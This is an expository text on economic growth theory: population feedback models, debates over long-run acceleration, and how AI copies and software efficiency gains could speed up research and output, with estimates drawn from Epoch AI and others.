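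Better use of talent stops adding to growth once there are no barriers left to remove. Jones's figure for it comes from a study of women and Black Americans entering professions that had discriminated against them. Their entry added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. The share of people doing research has the most room left to grow, because it is still small. But the growth of research effort already seems to be slowing in the United States and other rich countries. Growth in the world total has slowed less, mainly because China has expanded its research.

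Once all these sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth will remain. The slowdown would be gradual. If the research share stopped rising today, with β at 3, the contribution of ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent a year to a third of a percent. The long-run rate also depends on the disputed value of r. With Ekerdt and Wu's corrected figure, a population growing 1 percent a year could sustain growth of 1.08 percent a year.

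Jones sees two ways people could postpone the slowdown. As China and India grow richer, many more of their most talented people will have the chance to become researchers. Women are still underrepresented among inventors, and removing the barriers they face could raise annual US growth by up to 0.3 percentage points. Both changes would raise the research share or the quality of researchers, so their gains too would eventually run out. Jones also considers a third possibility, that machines take over some of the research.

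Population growth is also unlikely to stay at 1 percent. It has been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965 and in low-income countries since 1990. Jones finds that if it turns negative, living standards level off in Romer's model as well as his own, even though ideas never get harder to find in Romer's. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, the growth rate in Romer's model shrinks at the same rate, so technology that starts out growing at 1 percent a year would level off at about 2.7 times its present level. The equivalent figure for a β of 3.1, calculated earlier, was 1.68 times.

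## Population and the acceleration of growth over the long run

The models so far take population growth as given. For most of history, though, population depended on technology, because a better plough or a new crop let the same land feed more people. More people then had more ideas, and some of those ideas raised food production again. Growth theorists use this loop to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years, and its breakdown to explain why growth later stopped accelerating.

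Thomas Malthus described one half of the loop in 1798. When people had more than enough to live on, their numbers grew until income per person fell back to its old level. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon described the other half. If each person has some chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them because ideas are nonrival. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined the two halves in one model.

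### Why the growth rate rises with population

Write N for population and s for land's share of output. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be set to 1, and output is

Y = A × N^(1−s)

Income per person is therefore A / N^s, which falls as more people share the land and rises as technology improves.

1. Malthus's assumption keeps income per person constant, so A must rise in proportion to N^s. Hence growth of N = (1/s) × (growth of A). If s is a third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, doubling technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income.
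2. Everyone is a potential inventor, so research effort equals population. The simplest version sets λ to 1 and β to 0, as Romer did, which gives growth of A = δN.
3. Putting these together, growth of N = (δ/s) × N.

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate.

To see what curve this produces, write c for δ/s. The number of people added per year is cN², because a population of N is growing at the rate cN. When N rises at that speed, 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year. It falls in a straight line, so it reaches zero at some date T, which means that

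N = 1 / (c × (T − t))

where t is the current date. This is the equation of a hyperbola. Each doubling of the population takes half of the time remaining before T. The earlier example of a singularity, with doublings that took 35, 17½ and 8¾ years, followed exactly this curve.

Kremer also considers what happens if ideas get harder to find. Population then grows at a rate proportional to N^(λ − sβ), so growth accelerates whenever r is greater than s. Feeding twice as many people at the same income takes s doublings of technology, and doubling research effort eventually produces r doublings. If r is 0.32 and s is a third, population grows at a nearly constant rate. Kremer also tries an s of 0.1, for an economy that builds more capital as its output grows, and growth then accelerates even if r is only 0.32.

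His own estimate of r is 2, far above the range of 0.3 to 1 that modern evidence supports. He gets it by assuming that technology now grows 2 percent a year and that research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1 percent. Research effort has grown much faster than population, so his estimate is too high.

### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BC to 1990. The best-fitting straight line relating population growth to population size passes almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts, with a slope of 0.524 percentage points of annual growth per billion people. The table compares that slope with the growth he recorded between successive dates in his series.

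| Start of period | Population (millions) | Recorded growth (% a year) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

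The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but this fit depends mainly on the modern figures. Around 5000 BC, population grew 13 times as fast as the slope implies, but the difference is only 0.03 percentage points, so it hardly affects the fit. Leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly affects it either. Kremer replies that the early growth rates were certainly tiny, even if nobody knows exactly how tiny. Random errors in the population figures should also bias the results against his hypothesis, because underestimating the population at one date exaggerates the growth that follows and makes small populations appear to grow quickly.

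The population record is hard to explain by technology speeding up its own growth regardless of how many people there are. Kremer calculates that β would have to be about −3 for this explanation to fit, meaning that each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not come close to rising eightfold.

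### Regions that the rising sea cut off

The world has only one population history, so Kremer looked for regions that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The last column below shows the population densities Kremer's model predicts for 1500, after he adjusted the model to match the Old World.

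| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | matched |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer notes that if technology were unrelated to population, there would be only a 1 in 24 chance of the four main regions falling into this order.

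Another possible explanation is that a larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. Tasmania is harder to explain this way, because its people had once made bone tools and lost the skill. The model predicts population density about right for Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is only a sixth of the actual density. To match the Old World at all, it needs population growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in the world series. Kremer thinks that poor early data and differences in land quality may explain part of the gap.

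### How smaller families broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with the food supply immediately. But a population can only grow so fast. As technology improved faster and faster, population began to lag behind, and income per person started to rise.

Richer parents then chose to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. One explanation economists have proposed is that when wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially as women's pay rises relative to men's. Another is that parents may prefer to pay for more schooling for fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

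Suppose, for example, that λ and β are both 1 and land's share is a third. While the loop works, a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people, so research effort rises eightfold. But ideas are also twice as hard to find, so technology grows four times as fast as before.

Now suppose that population grows 1 percent a year regardless of technology. Doubling the level of technology still makes ideas twice as hard to find, but it no longer brings extra researchers. Growth therefore stops accelerating and settles at the semi-endogenous rate, r times population growth, which here is 1 percent a year.

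The timing fits this explanation only roughly. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, but world population growth was still speeding up until 1968. The fit is better if we count only the population of the industrial countries, which did most of the research and where families shrank earlier.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes more generally that growth almost never settles at a steady positive rate if output feeds back into every input, including people, machines, schooling and technology. Such models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate of its own. Falling returns to research do not change this by themselves. In Roodman's example, natural resources are the only fixed input and account for a tenth of production, so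 growth can accelerate as long as β is below 10. He puts the modern value of β at 4 when research effort is measured as spending adjusted only for consumer prices.

Roodman is not convinced that population growth explains the steadiness of modern economic growth. U.S. population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. Jones would answer that the share of people doing research rose over much of that time. But then steady growth resulted from two changes that happened to offset each other, and his answer gives no reason to expect them to keep doing so.

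### A hyperbola, a series of jumps or a single break

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population figures and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The demographic transition has since pulled population growth far below that curve, but a hyperbola could still describe the past well.

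Roodman fitted a similar curve to total world output since 10,000 BC. His model adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. In his preferred version, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. That is less than the doubling in Kremer's simple model, but any such increase leads to a singularity if it continues. The median date for the singularity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

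Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, and he thinks this prediction shows that the model leaves something out. In one of his simulations, where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero. The model also fits the last two centuries poorly, since growth was faster than it predicts during the nineteenth century and has fallen further and further below its predictions since 1960. When Roodman starts the series in 1,000,000 BC instead, the fitted model implies only about a 2 percent chance that humanity would ever take off.

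Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate. His preferred fit has world output doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output grows more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. The fit has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a hyperbola, though it has more parameters to adjust.

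World output has since grown more slowly than the preferred version implies. That version puts the midpoint of the slow change from farming to industry in 2020, when its equation implies that output should have been growing about 5.5 percent a year and speeding up. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is less than 4 percent a year.

Both curves depend on figures that may be too weak to support them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The output series also rely partly on population estimates. Hanson took most of his from DeLong (1998), who estimated early output largely from population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and fills many of the later gaps by assuming that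 income rose and fell with population.

Whether population growth appears to accelerate before 1500 depends on a disputed estimate of world population around AD 1. In Kremer's main series, growth rose from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500. But his appendix also lists estimates by Colin Clark, who put world population in AD 14 at 256 million, compared with about 170 million in the main series. If Clark's figures are used from that date on, growth slows from 0.042 percent a year before AD 14 to 0.034 percent a year between then and 1500.

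Garfinkel concludes that a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as hyperbolic growth over the long run. When he fitted only Kremer's data up to 1700, he could not rule out constant exponential growth, although he thinks the data are too poor to prove much either way. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention in early growth, much of which came from clearing land and spreading crops and animals to new places.

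Population also does not easily explain where the Industrial Revolution began. By Kremer's figures, China had 225 million people in 1750 and Europe had 140 million, yet Britain industrialized first. The historian Robert Allen attributes this to Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Kremer's defence is that his model describes the world as a whole. Ideas eventually spread, and institutions can determine which country uses them first.

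In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration. He argued that the data are best after 1500, and that growth in that period speeds up gradually, which a few constant growth rates fit badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in that period. Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data before 1700, it gave output as high as that of 1820 a probability of about 0.1, which makes the actual outcome somewhat surprising but not enough to settle the matter.

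Newer research questions whether growth was exponential even between the breaks. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that its path in the distant past looks like a series of straight lines with different slopes. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same result with other statistical methods. If they are right, percentage growth slowly falls until something makes the yearly increases larger. This view is closer to Garfinkel's reading than to Roodman's.

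### What the readings imply for a future acceleration

If the hyperbola is right, growth normally accelerates when output feeds back into research, and the steady growth of the last 150 years is the exception. But the curve describes a feedback loop in which more food led to more people, and that loop has stopped, so 2047 is not a useful forecast. Growth would return to the curve only if something else that output can pay for, such as machines, did the research.

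Hanson's eras imply a more sudden change with little warning, because the part of the economy growing in a new way can double many times before it is large enough to affect total output. If growth speeds up as much in the next era as it did in past transitions, output will double every one to three weeks. In his illustration, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. These numbers rest on only two or three past transitions, and his estimates of when the next one should arrive range from 1976 to 2120. Roodman pointed out that if eras like these kept arriving, each much shorter than the last, they too would lead to a singularity.

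If growth accelerated only once, in the Industrial Revolution, there is no pattern of acceleration to extend. Garfinkel thinks this gives less reason to expect another explosion in growth, though it does not rule one out. The Industrial Revolution would still show that the growth rate can rise severalfold and stay there. Whether AI could do the same would depend on how it changes research and production, because one past case is not enough to estimate a date or a probability. Christiano, who thinks continued acceleration is the most likely outcome, takes only a little more from the historical record. He summarizes it as "maybe, maybe not", but still sees it as a reason to doubt that the future must resemble the recent past.

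## AI copies: a research workforce that grows with data centres

AI models now do some of the thinking in research, and output can pay for more of them. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies at the same time as its chips allow:

number of AI copies = computing power available ÷ computing power each copy needs

An AI company pays to train a model once, however many copies it then runs. It can run more copies by buying more chips or by making the software more efficient, so that each copy needs less computing power.

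### How many copies today's chips could run

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tried this calculation for OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI then had the computing power of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, for running its models. That was enough for around 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage statistics suggested about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI's combined estimate was 19 trillion.

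Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person would. In software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

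A third method assumes that a copy needs as much computing power as a human brain, commonly estimated at 10^15 operations a second. By this method, the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers, far fewer than the other methods suggest. The results differ because GPT-5 needs hundreds of times fewer operations than this estimate to produce text at the speed of human thought. Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, whereas the token methods at least start from work that AI models have done.

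OpenAI owns only a small part of the world's chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If all of them ran copies at OpenAI's ratio, they would do the work of about 220 million people. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 6 billion tokens a second when running a large open model on the long documents that AI agents work with. At the token rates from METR's tests, that could equal anywhere from 5 million to 650 million workers.

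These workers can do only the tasks AI can already do, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees. Even if they could, they would add only about 0.2 percent to the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. They would matter far more in AI research, since the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on the supply of memory chips. The memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. The United States has about 165 million workers, but agents and workers can't be compared one for one, because an agent can run day and night and may fail at much of what a worker does.

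### How fast the chip stock is growing

The world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That average includes an exceptional surge after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, but since 2024 Epoch AI has found growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually match it. The total's growth is already close, at 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

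The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. Memory speed probably explains much of the difference. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model and the preceding text from memory, and with long texts this takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory speed has been growing faster than arithmetic speed, so the number of copies can grow faster than computing power.

By comparison, human research effort growing 4 percent a year takes more than 17 years to double.

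### From more copies to faster growth

Write f for the share of research tasks that AI does. If people do the rest, a simple formula for total research effort is

R = (AI copies)^f × (human researchers)^(1−f)

This formula assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1. σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is 1, the AI tasks and the human tasks keep the same weights in research however many copies there are. If σ were below 1, the tasks left to people would increasingly limit research. If it were above 1, the copies' share of the work would grow until research effort rose almost as fast as computing power.

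Suppose f is 10 percent, human research effort grows 4 percent a year, and r is 0.32, as in the American economy.

1. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is a rate of 119 percent when it compounds continuously. The copies do a tenth of the tasks, so they add 11.9 percentage points to the growth of research effort.
2. People do the other nine-tenths and add 3.6 points. Research effort therefore grows about 15 percent a year instead of 4 percent.
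3. Multiplying by r gives TFP growth of about 5 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent without AI. Technology doubles every 14 years instead of every 54.

The next table gives the long-run growth of TFP for other values of f and for slower growth in computing power.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Computing power grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year | 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
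| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 percent | 5% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 30 percent | 12% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 50 percent | 20% | 16% | 3.8% |
| All | 38% | 31% | 6.4% |

Every entry is a constant growth rate, so this is faster exponential growth, not super-exponential growth. Growth does rise during the changeover. In the 10 percent example, it passes 2 percent after five years, 3 percent after ten and 4.4 percent after twenty, before levelling off at 5 percent. It would rise further only if AI took over more tasks or computing power grew even faster.

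The example also needs computing power to keep growing for a very long time. Twenty years of 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply it by more than 20 billion. The table shows how strongly growth depends on the supply of computing power, but the entries in the first two columns are not realistic long-run forecasts.

### The economic feedback loop

So far, the analysis has taken growth in computing power as given, just as the simplest growth models take population growth as given. But companies have to pay for chips, and they can buy more of them when the economy produces more. This creates the economic feedback loop, because the added chips run more AI copies, whose research and other work both raise output.

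Davidson's 2021 argument for explosive growth is based on this loop. If AI systems could do people's work in both production and research, more output would again bring more researchers, as it did before the demographic transition, when richer parents began choosing to have fewer children. The owners of a profitable data centre have no similar reason to want fewer chips as they grow richer.

To see why growth could then keep speeding up, suppose that machines, including AI, can do all work and never wear out, and that society spends constant shares of its output on new machines and on research. Let λ be 1 and r be 0.32.

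1. The stock of machines doubles. With the same technology, output doubles as well, because the new machines can staff a second copy of every factory.
2. Since research gets a constant share of output, cumulative research has doubled too, which raises technology by 25 percent.
3. Output is now 2.5 times as high, and so is spending on new machines. The stock of machines has only doubled, so its percentage growth rate has risen by a quarter, and the next doubling takes a fifth less time.

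If the first doubling took 20 years, the second would take 16, the third about 13 and the fourth about 10. All the doublings together would take roughly 100 years. In this calculation, the growth rate rises without limit even though ideas get harder to find, but the rise is fairly gentle for decades.

The same calculation does not produce faster growth when people are still needed. If the number of workers is fixed and machines have their usual weight of 0.3 in production, doubling the machines raises output by about 23 percent. Better technology might raise output by another 25 percent. Spending on new machines would then be about 1.5 times its earlier level, but the stock of machines would have doubled, so growth would slow.

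Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the argument with the same value of r. They point out that growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines raised output by only about 60 percent, which leaves some room for land or other fixed resources to limit output. They consider this fairly strong evidence because the underlying theory also fits the broad history of growth, but they give some weight to rival theories in which institutions matter more than the number of researchers.

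Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument holds even without technological progress. If companies can build AI workers as well as machines, they can double both and so double output. The economy then grows at a constant rate, which depends on the saving rate and the cost of an AI worker. In 2023, an Nvidia-type chip that matched the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second cost roughly $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that at this price, an economy that saved 20 percent of its income would grow 30 percent a year. Many Western countries have saved that much. Delays of a few years in building the machines would lower the growth rate only slightly.

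This calculation assumes that an AI worker equals the average American worker at everything. The $15,000 covers computing hardware to match a human brain, but not a robot body, and in 2023 no software came close to using that hardware as well as a brain would. The calculation is best read as an estimate of what would happen after AI could replace people, since it gives no reason to think that AI will.

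Both works also estimated how likely explosive growth was, meaning growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. These estimates were judgements rather than the results of a formula. In 2021, Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and thought stagnation was plausible too, because population growth is slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing in 2023, report that Davidson put the probability at 30 percent this century, provided that sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against much confidence in that number.

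Davidson's main evidence against much faster growth was a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. He gave the survey limited weight because it did not mention AI and showed the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century.

### Chips, power and money

Computing power has grown since 2022 partly because AI has taken a larger share of the economy's resources, and that share cannot grow indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Six more doublings would take it to 90 percent. Long before then, growth in computing power would have to come from cheaper chips or a larger economy.

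Financing is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Worldwide AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks building data centres even faster would require "dramatic economic changes".

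Electricity is another limit. The chips counted in January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year for five years, it would multiply by almost 120. Without more efficient chips, that would require around 1,200 gigawatts, more than twice the average use of the United States. New chips need less power per operation, so the real requirement would be lower, but still very large.

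Chip makers also can't expand much by taking supplies from other industries. Epoch AI found that four designers of AI chips already used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. More AI chips will therefore require new factories.

AI companies can for a while add copies faster than the world adds chips, by using a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of it in 2025, so their share can rise at most three- to fivefold. They also have to divide their computing power between research and paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

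Growth in new computing power may have recently fallen further below 2.5-fold, but the apparent drop is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may constrain computing power. But their model includes the economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and so loosens these limits. This loop could be fast or slow. If computing power grew only 20 percent a year, even fully automated research would raise TFP by 6.4 percent a year (last column of the table). That is about five times the American rate but far below 30 percent. For growth to keep rising from there, the extra output would have to make computing power grow faster each year.

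### Do identical copies do the same work twice?

A million copies of one model might all have the same idea. Such duplication would mean a low λ in the idea production function, which lowers the return to research. The historical r of 0.32 already includes duplication among human researchers, so only extra duplication among copies matters. If λ for the copies were half of what it is for people, TFP in the example where AI does 10 percent of research tasks would grow about 3 percent a year instead of 5.

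In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the problem could be worse than a low λ. Any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, which Trammell finds implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, its productivity will not double in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. There is therefore a limit to how many researchers can do useful work at once.

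In AI research too, many experiments consist of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments side by side but don't shorten any single one. The copies must also divide up the work and learn from each other's results, and their shared biases make this harder. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

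In other ways, copies should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Developers could also train them to think differently from one another. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when machines take over research. For the growth rate to keep climbing after that, the number of copies that can usefully work together would have to keep rising. If it rose as fast as research effort, the standard growth models would still hold. If it rose much more slowly, automating research might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it indefinitely.

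Faster copies can partly substitute for more copies. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 50 people's thinking in sequence, so it can build on its earlier results instead of repeating them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projects that a leading company will be running about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power. The extra speed would shorten the thinking but not the experiments, which are limited by the speed of the chips or the laboratory work.

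Past growth gives little guidance on how serious duplication would be. The American estimates of r come from a period when research effort grew about 4 percent a year, and Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than difficulty coordinating them. That could change if their number more than doubled every year. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time to solve it. The results would show how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number.

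## Software upgrades: more copies per chip, and better minds

If AI copies do the research that makes their own software more efficient, they create a feedback loop that could run on a fixed stock of chips. Many papers call a self-sustaining acceleration from this loop a "software intelligence explosion".

### More copies on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, explain the loop with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI copy writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy discoveries are gone, the two copies need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which take four copies four and a half months.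 Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two copies finish them in a month and a half. The third doubling takes four and a half papers, which four copies write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

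The idea production function gives the same result. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, then

R = C × A

and the growth rate of software efficiency is

growth of A = δ (C × A)^λ A^(−β) = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and about 1.7 when it speeds up.

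Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, so the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than three years. All the doublings, including the first, would fit into 46 months, or 7.7 times the length of the first. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last. Software still improves 32-fold in the first four years, but ten doublings take 15 years.

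Setting β to 1 makes λ equal to r, so the faster case has a λ of 1.2. Doubling the number of copies would then more than double the rate of discovery, which is hard to believe when copies sometimes repeat each other's work. A lower λ doesn't change whether progress speeds up, but it makes the change more gradual. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought, use an effective λ of 0.3 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), partly because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. The table gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before.

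| Return to research, r | β = 1 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 35% longer | 9% longer |
| 1 | the same | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3 | 75% shorter | 37% shorter | 13% shorter |

With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, all the doublings together take about 29 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times. For the first few doublings, an acceleration this mild would be hard to tell from steady exponential growth.

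Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when AI first takes over all AI research. If r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and improve software roughly 30-fold. They consider this similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems when they wrote, though that improvement came partly from more and better chips.

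The size of the workforce at that point also depends on efficiency. The chips that train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI able to do every research task might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then determine how soon the copies could do more work than human researchers.

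The copies in this equation never get smarter. Toby Ord points this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and prefers to call the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. The equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which he thinks would eventually hold back the acceleration.

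### How fast AI software has been improving

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power newer methods need to reach the same performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less computing power by 2026, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 2024. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, collects this and several other estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The table converts them into yearly rates.

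| What became cheaper | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running open language models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | not given |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, leaving only 2.6-fold for everything else. Citing the same work, Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest.

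If many past innovations helped only because training runs kept growing, a loop that runs on fixed hardware may improve software more slowly. Davidson and Houlden suspect that each new scale of hardware made a new set of discoveries easy. But today's stock of chips is already very large, and researchers may not have found all the methods that work well at that scale.

The number of copies depends on the cost of running a model, but most of the evidence concerns the cost of training one. Prices for running models at a fixed level of performance have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, though these figures also reflect cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. Some of the savings also require extra training, because a developer can train a small model for longer and then run it cheaply. The 3.2-fold estimate in the table removes the effect of better hardware,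 but it depends on a small number of open models between April 2024 and November 2025.

Other estimates are higher because they also count gains from what developers do to a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year.

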